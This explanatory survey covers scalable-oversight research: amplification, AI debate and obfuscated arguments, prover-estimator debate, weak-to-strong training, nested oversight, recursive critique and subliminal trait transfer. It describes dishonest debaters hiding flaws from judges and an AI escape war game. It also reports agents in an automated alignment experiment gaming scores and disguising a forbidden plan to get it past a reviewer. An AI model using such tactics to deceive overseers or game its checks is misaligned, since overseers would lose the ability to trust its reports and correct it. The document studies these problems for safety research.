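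An argument might stay convincing at every level of abstraction, making it a fixed point that further rounds of amplification don't weaken. In the recurrence eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + δ, λ would equal 1 because the error would pass in full from each level to the next. Attacking the system would then never be harder than finding that argument, however many rounds developers ran.

Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure such an argument would be a failure. If people still find an argument convincing after examining their reasons for accepting it, and then their reasons for trusting those reasons, they may be right to accept it. This reply is less persuasive if one blind spot affects every level. People who all misunderstand probability in the same way could accept a fallacy, approve of the reasoning that led them to accept it, and approve of that approval.

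He later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. One commenter on his prize for criticisms objected that a system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation. A suitable input could then lead the agents through a harmful computation even though each of them sees only harmless pieces. Keeping the agents from seeing the whole makes each of them safer, but also makes it harder for the group to notice such an input.

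### How simple the pieces have to be

In a later essay, Christiano argued that security amplification is likely to be possible, using a measure of how complex an input is. Suppose the simplest input that can make a person misbehave has complexity kᴬ, and a group can break any question into pieces simpler than kᴬ. Each member then sees only safe pieces, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

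He measured a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning person would be to produce it when asked for a random question. If the person would produce it with probability μ, its complexity is −log μ. In base 2, a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits.

In this definition, the person sometimes (Christiano supposed half the time) picks a random question and then names a subquestion that would come up in answering it. A subquestion such as "When did this happen?" can come from many questions, so the person can arrive at it in many ways. If every question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as nobody could identify the parent from it with a probability above 1/32. The subquestion therefore has to leave out about five bits of information about the parent.

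Developers can partly test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimated that one person could produce about 200,000 random questions a year, and guessed that people deliberately looking for harmful questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A small team could therefore test the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions, or about 27 bits. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but fairly unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. He didn't know where between these figures attacks would begin to appear.

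He was certain that this definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. One difficulty is that an intelligent adversary doesn't produce questions at random and may easily construct an input that a person would almost never think of. The argument therefore protects the system only if complexity is a good guide to how hard attacks are to construct.

The argument also assumes that a group of corrigible people behaves corrigibly, and Christiano showed how innocent steps could break this assumption. If one person asks what the user values and another asks which action is best according to those values, the group has begun to optimise for its own idea of what she values, although nobody meant to stop deferring to her. Christiano thought that people in the tree would have to understand which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and that good sense alone wouldn't be enough.

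### Setting one AI against another

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, addresses deliberate errors by rewarding a second AI for finding them. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of one AI writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer objects to a single step, which relies on a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can now decide who is right by checking the version number, without understanding the rest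 of the program.

Like amplification, debate divides a question into smaller ones, but it follows only one path through the resulting tree. If every claim rests on ten others and there are six levels, the full argument ends in a million small claims, but the judge has to settle only one of them. This is enough if the debater who is right can always lead the judge to a flaw in the other side's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could in principle settle questions that would take exponentially many steps to check in full. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so a debater could always find a flaw if there was one.

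### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. In each debate, one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other defended a wrong one. The team screened the judges for attention and critical reasoning, and chose only those who had got at least one easier physics problem wrong, so that they would need the debaters' help.

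Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. The team therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. Because human debaters can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

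A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and the team had no remedy for this problem. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Barnes and Christiano used prime numbers as a simple illustration. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A debater who falsely says that the number is prime can claim that it has no prime factors below some value and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they can't tell which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would be a problem in practice, because an opponent might convince the judge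 that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They found no such obvious warning sign in the physics arguments.

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but doesn't know which step is wrong, so can say only that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. The dishonest debater insists that every step is right. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. The judge would have to check 100 steps for a 10% chance of finding the error, and 950 for a 95% chance.

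A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says every step is right, the other says there must be a mistake somewhere, and the steps the judge checks are all correct. The judge has no good reason to accept the sound argument and reject the flawed one.

If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1%, some arguments of this length would be sound, but an obfuscated argument always contains exactly one mistake, so it is never sound.

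This is a compounding failure. The steps can be arranged as a tree with three levels below the conclusion, where every claim rests on ten others. The conclusion is certainly false. Each of the ten claims below it has a 10% chance of being false, each of the hundred below those has a 1% chance, and each of the thousand steps at the bottom has a 0.1% chance. The probability of error grows tenfold at each level up the tree, so λ is 10. Anyone who inspects only one part of the tree sees too little risk to object.

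Amplification has the same weakness. The team explained in a comment that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a tree containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a tree gives a wrong answer, and developers can't always distinguish it from a good tree with a right answer unless they unpack the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion stays correct unless it has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an expert may be justifiably confident because of tacit knowledge that a layperson can't check step by step.

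A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the grounds for suspicion might be hard to defend. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach will become messy, but a judge can't check that feeling. The team also acknowledged that it hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the experiments don't show how often obfuscation would succeed against a fresh opponent.

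### Writing out the whole argument

Debaters can avoid the problem by giving up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the assumption that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people could judge. For the software change, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of recursive debate, that debaters need to explain only the small part in dispute.

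### Betting on where the doubt lies

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced a protocol that keeps the recursion but gives the two AI systems different jobs. The prover answers a question and supports its answer with subclaims. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find a flaw in any of them.

The prover first answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover then bets that this probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. The prover also divides the question into a few subclaims that together settle it. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, taking into account how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.

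These new probabilities imply a probability for the original question. If it differs from the estimator's earlier estimate in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover loses if the difference is in the other direction. The prover then chooses one subclaim as the question for the next round. In the last round, a person judges a claim directly, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that verdict.

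In the argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator can report that the conclusion is false and that exactly one of the ten claims below it is false, which gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. At the next two levels it can give 99% and 99.9%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing one round with another. Suppose the last round has 1,000 points at stake, and the prover bets that 99.9% is too low. It wins one point 999 times out of 1,000 and loses 999 points the other time, so it breaks even on average. To do better, the prover would need to have some information about where the flaw is.

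An honest prover is in a stronger position. If the estimator assigns a low probability to a true answer, it must either assign a low probability to one of the subclaims too or contradict its earlier estimate. A contradiction earns the prover an immediate reward. Otherwise, the prover can follow the low probabilities down the tree to a claim that a person confirms. The stakes grow with each round, so the prover's eventual gain outweighs any earlier losses.

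Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can guarantee itself a certain minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. They also proved that for every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to about this minimum times the share of questions it answers correctly, and that this estimator doesn't need much more computation. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 80% of the time can get only about 80% of the honest prover's guaranteed minimum. If training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can and the prover chooses its strategy expecting this, nearly all the prover's answers will be correct.

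### How much errors can grow

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can't have a large effect on its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors combine. So ρ is the value of λ when an adversary decides which errors occur together.

For a majority vote among three agents who should all agree, ρ is 1.5, because the adversary can turn a 1% error rate for each agent into a 1.5% error rate for the majority. If a conclusion needs all ten of its premises, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 200 out of 300 studies do, about 50 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To overturn it every time, the adversary could pick a different 50 each time, but each favourable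 study would still have to be wrong a quarter of the time on average, so ρ is 4. With 2,000 favourable studies out of 3,000, ρ would still be 4.

If errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion, ρ can't be below 1, because the adversary can make all the decisive errors at once. Independent errors can shrink from level to level, but errors an adversary chooses stay the same size at best, and stability limits how fast they grow.

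How fast errors grow determines how much training the protocol needs. With d levels, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they get a useful training signal. For ten levels, this is about 58 debates if ρ is 1.5, about 1,000 if it is 2, and about a million if it is 4. A chain of 1,024 necessary steps, repeatedly split in half, has ten levels and a ρ of 2. The protocol then needs roughly as many debates as there are steps, so it has little advantage over checking steps at random.

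The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct. The estimator can cast slight doubt on many subclaims, and together these doubts can defeat a conclusion that depends on all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. A dishonest prover no longer wins with an obfuscated argument, but an honest one may lose with a sound argument if it can't find a stable way to present it. The researchers suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, which depend on every step, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

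### The limits of the theorem

The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by the definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who did not write the original preprint found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build one. The construction in the proof needs the true answers, which nobody could compute for hard questions. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim, which comes to 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Provers therefore have to divide each question into only a few parts, which makes the tree deeper.

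The guarantee is also an average over questions, and the judge's reward can be wrong for any particular question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe some averaging of this kind is necessary, but it means that someone who chooses the questions could still look for ones on which the trained prover fails. The theorem doesn't make that search harder, which security amplification was meant to do.

Errors can also enter through the human verdict at the end of a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which describes how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe, has to assume that the human input is good. If people are systematically wrong about some kind of claim, a prover can learn to steer debates towards claims of that kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors as an open problem, and also note that debaters might hide information in their subclaims.

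### What experiments have tested

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, but said it shouldn't greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She thought the paper's title was a bit misleading because it refers to avoiding obfuscation, and she wanted to see more experiments. The 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract refers only to mitigating the problem. Another commenter thought debate's practical value would depend on how expensive the training was, because current models already apply some of what they learn on checkable tasks to less clear-cut ones.

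*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* criticises a method the earlier preprint used to make arguments stable. The method took a majority vote among several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and assumed that they were independent, so it fails if they have a common source. The critic doesn't work on debate, and no one who does had checked the analysis. The corrected paper no longer includes the method. Its new definition of stability allows errors to coincide in any way, so it doesn't depend on independent evidence. However, the definition is no easier to meet when the evidence is independent, which makes stability harder to achieve.

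Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) reports the first complete trial of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning. The trial used reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. Although Guan and Hou took care to match the rewards to the theory, they describe the outcome as a failure caused by misaligned incentives. This is evidence that matching the rewards to the theorem isn't enough to make the protocol work. It doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only if training reaches the right equilibrium.

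Other forms of debate have done better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that in the Google DeepMind experiments, accuracy rose along with the judge's rewards when the models trained by debating, so debate can reduce the harm from optimising for approval. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which only one AI argues its case to the judge. On code, logic and mathematics tasks, debate improved the results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, and the judges above that level were only somewhat weaker than the debaters. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates by Claude Opus 4.6. A person overseeing a far more capable system might fall below that level.

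No published work seems to test the stability assumption itself. Researchers could test it by collecting arguments that trained provers produce, reversing the answers to different combinations of subclaims, and recording which combinations change the conclusion. An argument with ten subclaims has only 1,023 combinations to try.

The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up hint at what such a test might find. Two of them had around 30 claims when less than half of the argument was complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on an individual claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If honest arguments are usually this delicate, prover-estimator debate will reject many of them.

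## Whether errors grow when each model helps to train the next

If developers train a model on a judge's verdicts in debates, the model may learn the judge's mistakes too. When that model helps to judge its successor, those mistakes become part of the standard the successor has to meet. Whether they grow over many rounds depends largely on how much each model copies the mistakes of its teacher.

### What a student copies

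Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 20% of them wrong. If its mistakes are random, most reviews of any given kind still have the right label, so a student that learns the general pattern can be right much more than 80% of the time. If the mistakes instead come from taking every sarcastic review literally, the student can learn this habit as easily as any other pattern, and more examples will only reinforce it. In the recurrence eₖ₊₁ ≤ λeₖ + δ, λ is near 0 for random mistakes and near 1 for mistakes that the student copies faithfully.

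Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using simple classifiers that answered science questions. The teacher could use only some of the features that a language model had extracted from each question. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce every mistake the teacher made, and it ended up little better than the teacher. The team then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the teacher's error rate. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

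In a third version, they randomly flipped some of a teacher's own labels. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's systematic ones.

Burns and colleagues trained strong language models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones, and the students nearly always outperformed their teachers. The team measured the share of the performance gap that each student recovered. If a teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. On language tasks such as judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half. They also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did.

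One explanation is that a strong model can already do the task, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. An extra training term that reinforced students' own confident answers helped further. It raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

Two results make this less reassuring for a recursion. First, students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, the kind of judgement an overseer has to make. Second, when Burns and colleagues made the teacher's opinion easy to copy by adding it to the end of every question, students recovered about 0.2% of the gap instead of about 20%. The team warned that future models may be very good at predicting what a human overseer would say, including the overseer's mistakes.

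Theoretical work points to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that a strong model shouldn't be trained too much on a weak teacher's labels, because it will start to fit the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues had already seen this happen during a student's first pass through its training data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that when the student's prior knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is.

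### Three steps in chess

Burns and colleagues also tried what they called bootstrapping. A weak model taught a slightly stronger one, which taught a stronger one again, instead of the weak model teaching a very strong one directly. On chess puzzles they used three rounds of training, with two intermediate models before the final student.

Bootstrapping, in which each model helps to train the next, worked better than teaching the final student in one large step, especially for the biggest students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap between the first teacher and the final student widened, whereas with direct teaching it levelled off. But in preliminary experiments bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and didn't help at all in predicting people's preferences.

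Small steps may help only where large ones work especially badly, which would explain the difference. In chess, students recovered much less of the gap when the teacher was far weaker. On the other tasks, the share recovered stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened, so splitting the gap into smaller steps could help little. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

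Later work got better results from a chain of models by filtering out bad labels at every step. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a teacher's answer was right from the teacher's internal activations. They then trained the student only on the answers that the network rated most likely to be right. In one set of multiple-choice tests, about half of the teacher's answers were right, but 98% of those that passed the filter were.

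Filtering can make a large difference even over one step. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 73.8% on these tests before training. Training on a random selection of a weak teacher's answers raised its score only to 74.7%, while training on the filtered answers raised it to 80.9%. Training on correct answers would have raised it to 81.2%. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues made each student the next teacher, the gains accumulated, and the chain did better than direct teaching as the students grew larger.

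The filter has to learn from questions with known answers. These can come from a different test, but the filter became less reliable when the team moved it between kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The chain therefore relied on known answers from outside it to keep λ down. A recursion that goes beyond what people can check would need the filter to keep working on harder questions than any it had learned from. The experiments also measured whether answers were correct, which is weak evidence of whether a student shares its teacher's intentions.

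### The right number of overseers

When each model helps to train the next, smaller steps in capability keep each overseer closer to the model it supervises, but they also add more points at which oversight can fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this trade-off by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable adversary.

They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability

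p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games and estimated how each side's score depended on the general ability of the model playing it. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues assume that a failure at any step ruins the chain, so the probability of success is the product of the steps:

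P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and one extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's score in the game. Let a be the overseer's advantage, meaning its lead in the game over an adversary of equal general ability. With n equal steps, the adversary is 800/n points ahead in general ability each time, so H − G is 800/n − a. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then as follows:

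| Steps | Ability gap per step | a = 0 | a = 400 | a = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |
| 20 | 40 | under 0.01% | 9.3% | 78% |

When the overseer has an advantage of 400 points, four steps work best. A single step fails because the gap in ability between overseer and adversary is too wide. Twenty steps do no better, because even an overseer as able as its adversary loses one game in eleven despite the advantage. Without any advantage, each extra step makes the chain worse.

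More steps also help if overseers improve faster than adversaries as general ability rises, because the later steps are then easier. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in three of their games: debate, with the judge as the overseer; Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer; and a war game about an AI trying to escape from a company. In these games, the best number of steps grew with the total gap. In the fourth game, one model hid a harmful function in a program and another looked for it. Two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for wide ones.

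With a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chances of success were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden function and 9.4% for the war game. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These percentages don't predict how often real oversight would fail, because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and their adversaries were ordinary models instructed to cheat. Their calculation also leaves out slightly flawed overseers, since it assumes that each overseer either succeeds completely or causes the whole chain to fail. Engels and colleagues acknowledged that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound errors or weaken them.

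Partial damage would favour shorter chains. Suppose that in the example with an advantage of 400 points, each round of training takes 50 points off the next overseer's advantage. The chance of success falls from 33% to 20% with four steps, and from 27% to 3% with eight. Three steps would then be best, with a 23% chance of success.

### Why an overseer might have the advantage

In such a chain, each overseer must be able to supervise models as capable as itself, with some margin. Jan Leike, who had earlier proposed recursive reward modeling, gave reasons to expect this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's research plans. His central claim was that evaluation is easier than generation. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build. Most computer scientists also believe that many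 mathematical problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

His most relevant evidence concerned research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

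This shows that reviewers share some standard, but it is easy to overrate their agreement. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them on average. Reviewers could also agree because they favor the same fashionable but mistaken work. Leike limited the claim to getting a paper accepted, and left open whether such papers advance knowledge.

He discussed several other doubts. Evaluation may be much harder when somebody has designed the work to deceive. For instance, an attacker can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know about this attack would miss the flaw. Evaluation also usually relies on feedback from the world. But if a program might be dangerous to run, a reviewer has to judge it by reading alone, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding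 a hidden flaw. And if researchers optimise hard enough for any measure of good alignment research, that measure will eventually reward work that looks convincing but is fundamentally wrong.

Leike didn't think recursive reward modeling would work indefinitely, or that it needed to. He wanted it to lead to a system that could do alignment research better than people, which could then help with the remaining problems. This loosens the requirement on λ, since a chain that has to run for only a few rounds can tolerate some growth in error. But the system at the end of the chain would help design the rounds that follow, so a mistake it had inherited could still spread.

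### Critiques of critiques

If evaluating an answer is easier than producing it, evaluating a critique may be easier than writing one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested whether this holds over several levels. A critic read two answers to a multiple-choice question and gave its own verdict. A second-level critic read two such critiques along with the original answers, and a third-level critic read everything from the levels below. No model trained on the results, so the experiment tested only whether several levels of critique could supply good judgements for training.

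People judged other people's work in some tests and the work of two Qwen models in others. The models were better than these people at answering the questions unaided. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly at each level.

| Material and subject | Unaided | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work, maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
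| Human work, English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Smaller Qwen model, maths | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Larger Qwen model, maths | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Smaller Qwen model, English | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| Larger Qwen model, English | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Accuracy rose at every level when people judged other people. Some of the gain came from extra work, because each third-level verdict takes about as much effort as seven separate answers. But the critiques also added something that voting did not, since third-level critics in maths were right 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among seven answers.

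When people judged the models, most of the gain came at the first level, where the judges saw two answers from a more capable system. The third level was worse than the second in three of the four cases. These changes are small, since one question is worth about 1.6 points, but they give little support to the idea that evaluation keeps getting easier with depth.

Models did worse than people at this task. Across a range of tests, their critiques often failed to improve on the original answers. On difficult questions, the maths score of one model with 14 billion parameters rose slightly, from 31.7% for its first answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at the three levels of critique. Its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 25.7% to 39.6% at the first level, then stayed between 37% and 39%.

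Wen and colleagues also compared this model's critiques across the different combinations of right and wrong answers it received. When both answers were right, its critique was right 98.4% of the time. This fell to 55.5%, little better than chance, when one answer was right and one wrong, and to 1.1% when both were wrong.

At these rates, a round of critique hardly changes the error. If 30% of answers are wrong, critiques will be wrong about 28% of the time when the two answers fail independently and about 31% when they always fail together. Critique does little to remove shared mistakes, so a model trained on such verdicts would inherit them. Developers would need critics that could reject two matching wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues recommended training models specifically to find critical errors.

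### An owl in a list of numbers

Filters and critics can act only on what they can recognise in the training data. Cloud and colleagues' *Subliminal Learning* (2025) showed that a student can pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes an example in which a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of whole numbers, and a student that trains on those numbers comes to prefer owls as well. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that misalignment can pass to a student in the same way.

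Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student had started from the same initial weights. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to like owls. This shifts its weights slightly, and the shift can affect everything the model writes, including numbers. If a second copy of the original model learns to match those numbers, its weights tend to shift in a similar direction. The original analysis proved that, from a shared starting point, a small training step on any output of the teacher can move the student closer to the teacher but never farther away. The proof doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer.

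Tang and Anand (2026) later found, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, that traits could pass even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. When two models swapped roles as teacher and student, the effect could be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also reports transfer between different models, but much weaker than when teacher and student are the same model. Using an unrelated model as the teacher may therefore reduce the risk without removing it.

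Other features of a recursion could strengthen the effect. Distillation at scale produces a lot of data, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that more data can make a teacher's hidden traits easier for a student to pick up. Tang and Anand also got more consistent transfer, with less training, when students learned from the probabilities that a teacher assigned to each possible next token. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also acquire traits similar to the teacher's, so testing only for the exact trait could miss some of what they acquired.

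Removing suspicious examples doesn't reliably help. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from an agent with an unsafe bias after a filter had removed visible signs of the bias. In the remaining examples, the agent's actions had milder consequences than those of an unbiased model. A student that copied only these actions should have become more cautious, but the bias still transferred. The filtered examples were not completely neutral, however, because the biased agent's plans were so much shorter than the unbiased model's that a simple word-counting program could always tell them apart.

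Inheritance alone doesn't make an error compound. If each student acquires only part of its teacher's bias, λ is below 1 and the total bias stays bounded. It would keep growing if something else strengthened it, for example if the bias helped the student win an overseer's approval. Hidden transfer is a problem mainly because developers who inspect the training data may not notice the bias and so have no reason to correct it.

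### One link of the chain in practice

Frontier models already help to develop their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could also make other models safer.

The main experiment used teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one of ten problems, such as deception, flattery or revealing private information. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions. They also weren't allowed to train the small model on their own answers or those of any other frontier model, which ruled out the most direct way of passing on their own traits.

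The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't been targeting, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

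A smaller experiment was closer to a recursion, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on an index of general capability to Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. The best method needed only about 2,400 examples.

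This is encouraging evidence about one small step on problems researchers can already measure. The early version of Opus had received some alignment training before Sonnet began. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that the result covers only the ten problems, not alignment as a whole.

A monitor also found that agents in the main experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents made training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cases, so the count may leave out cheating that the model doesn't recognise.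 Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent more intent on high scores might tamper with the tests.

Many parts of alignment research have no test on which an agent can try to improve its score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents working on such tasks could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then train the next model with a flawed method and believe they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues recognise a similar danger in failures that are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict each generation's failures from the records of earlier generations.

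The improved Opus model did not go on to align a successor of its own, so the experiment measures how well one step can correct known faults but does not estimate λ for the faults that the tests missed. To estimate that λ, researchers could give the first model in a chain a harmless hidden flaw, let each model help to train the next without telling it about the flaw, and measure how much of the flaw remains after each round.
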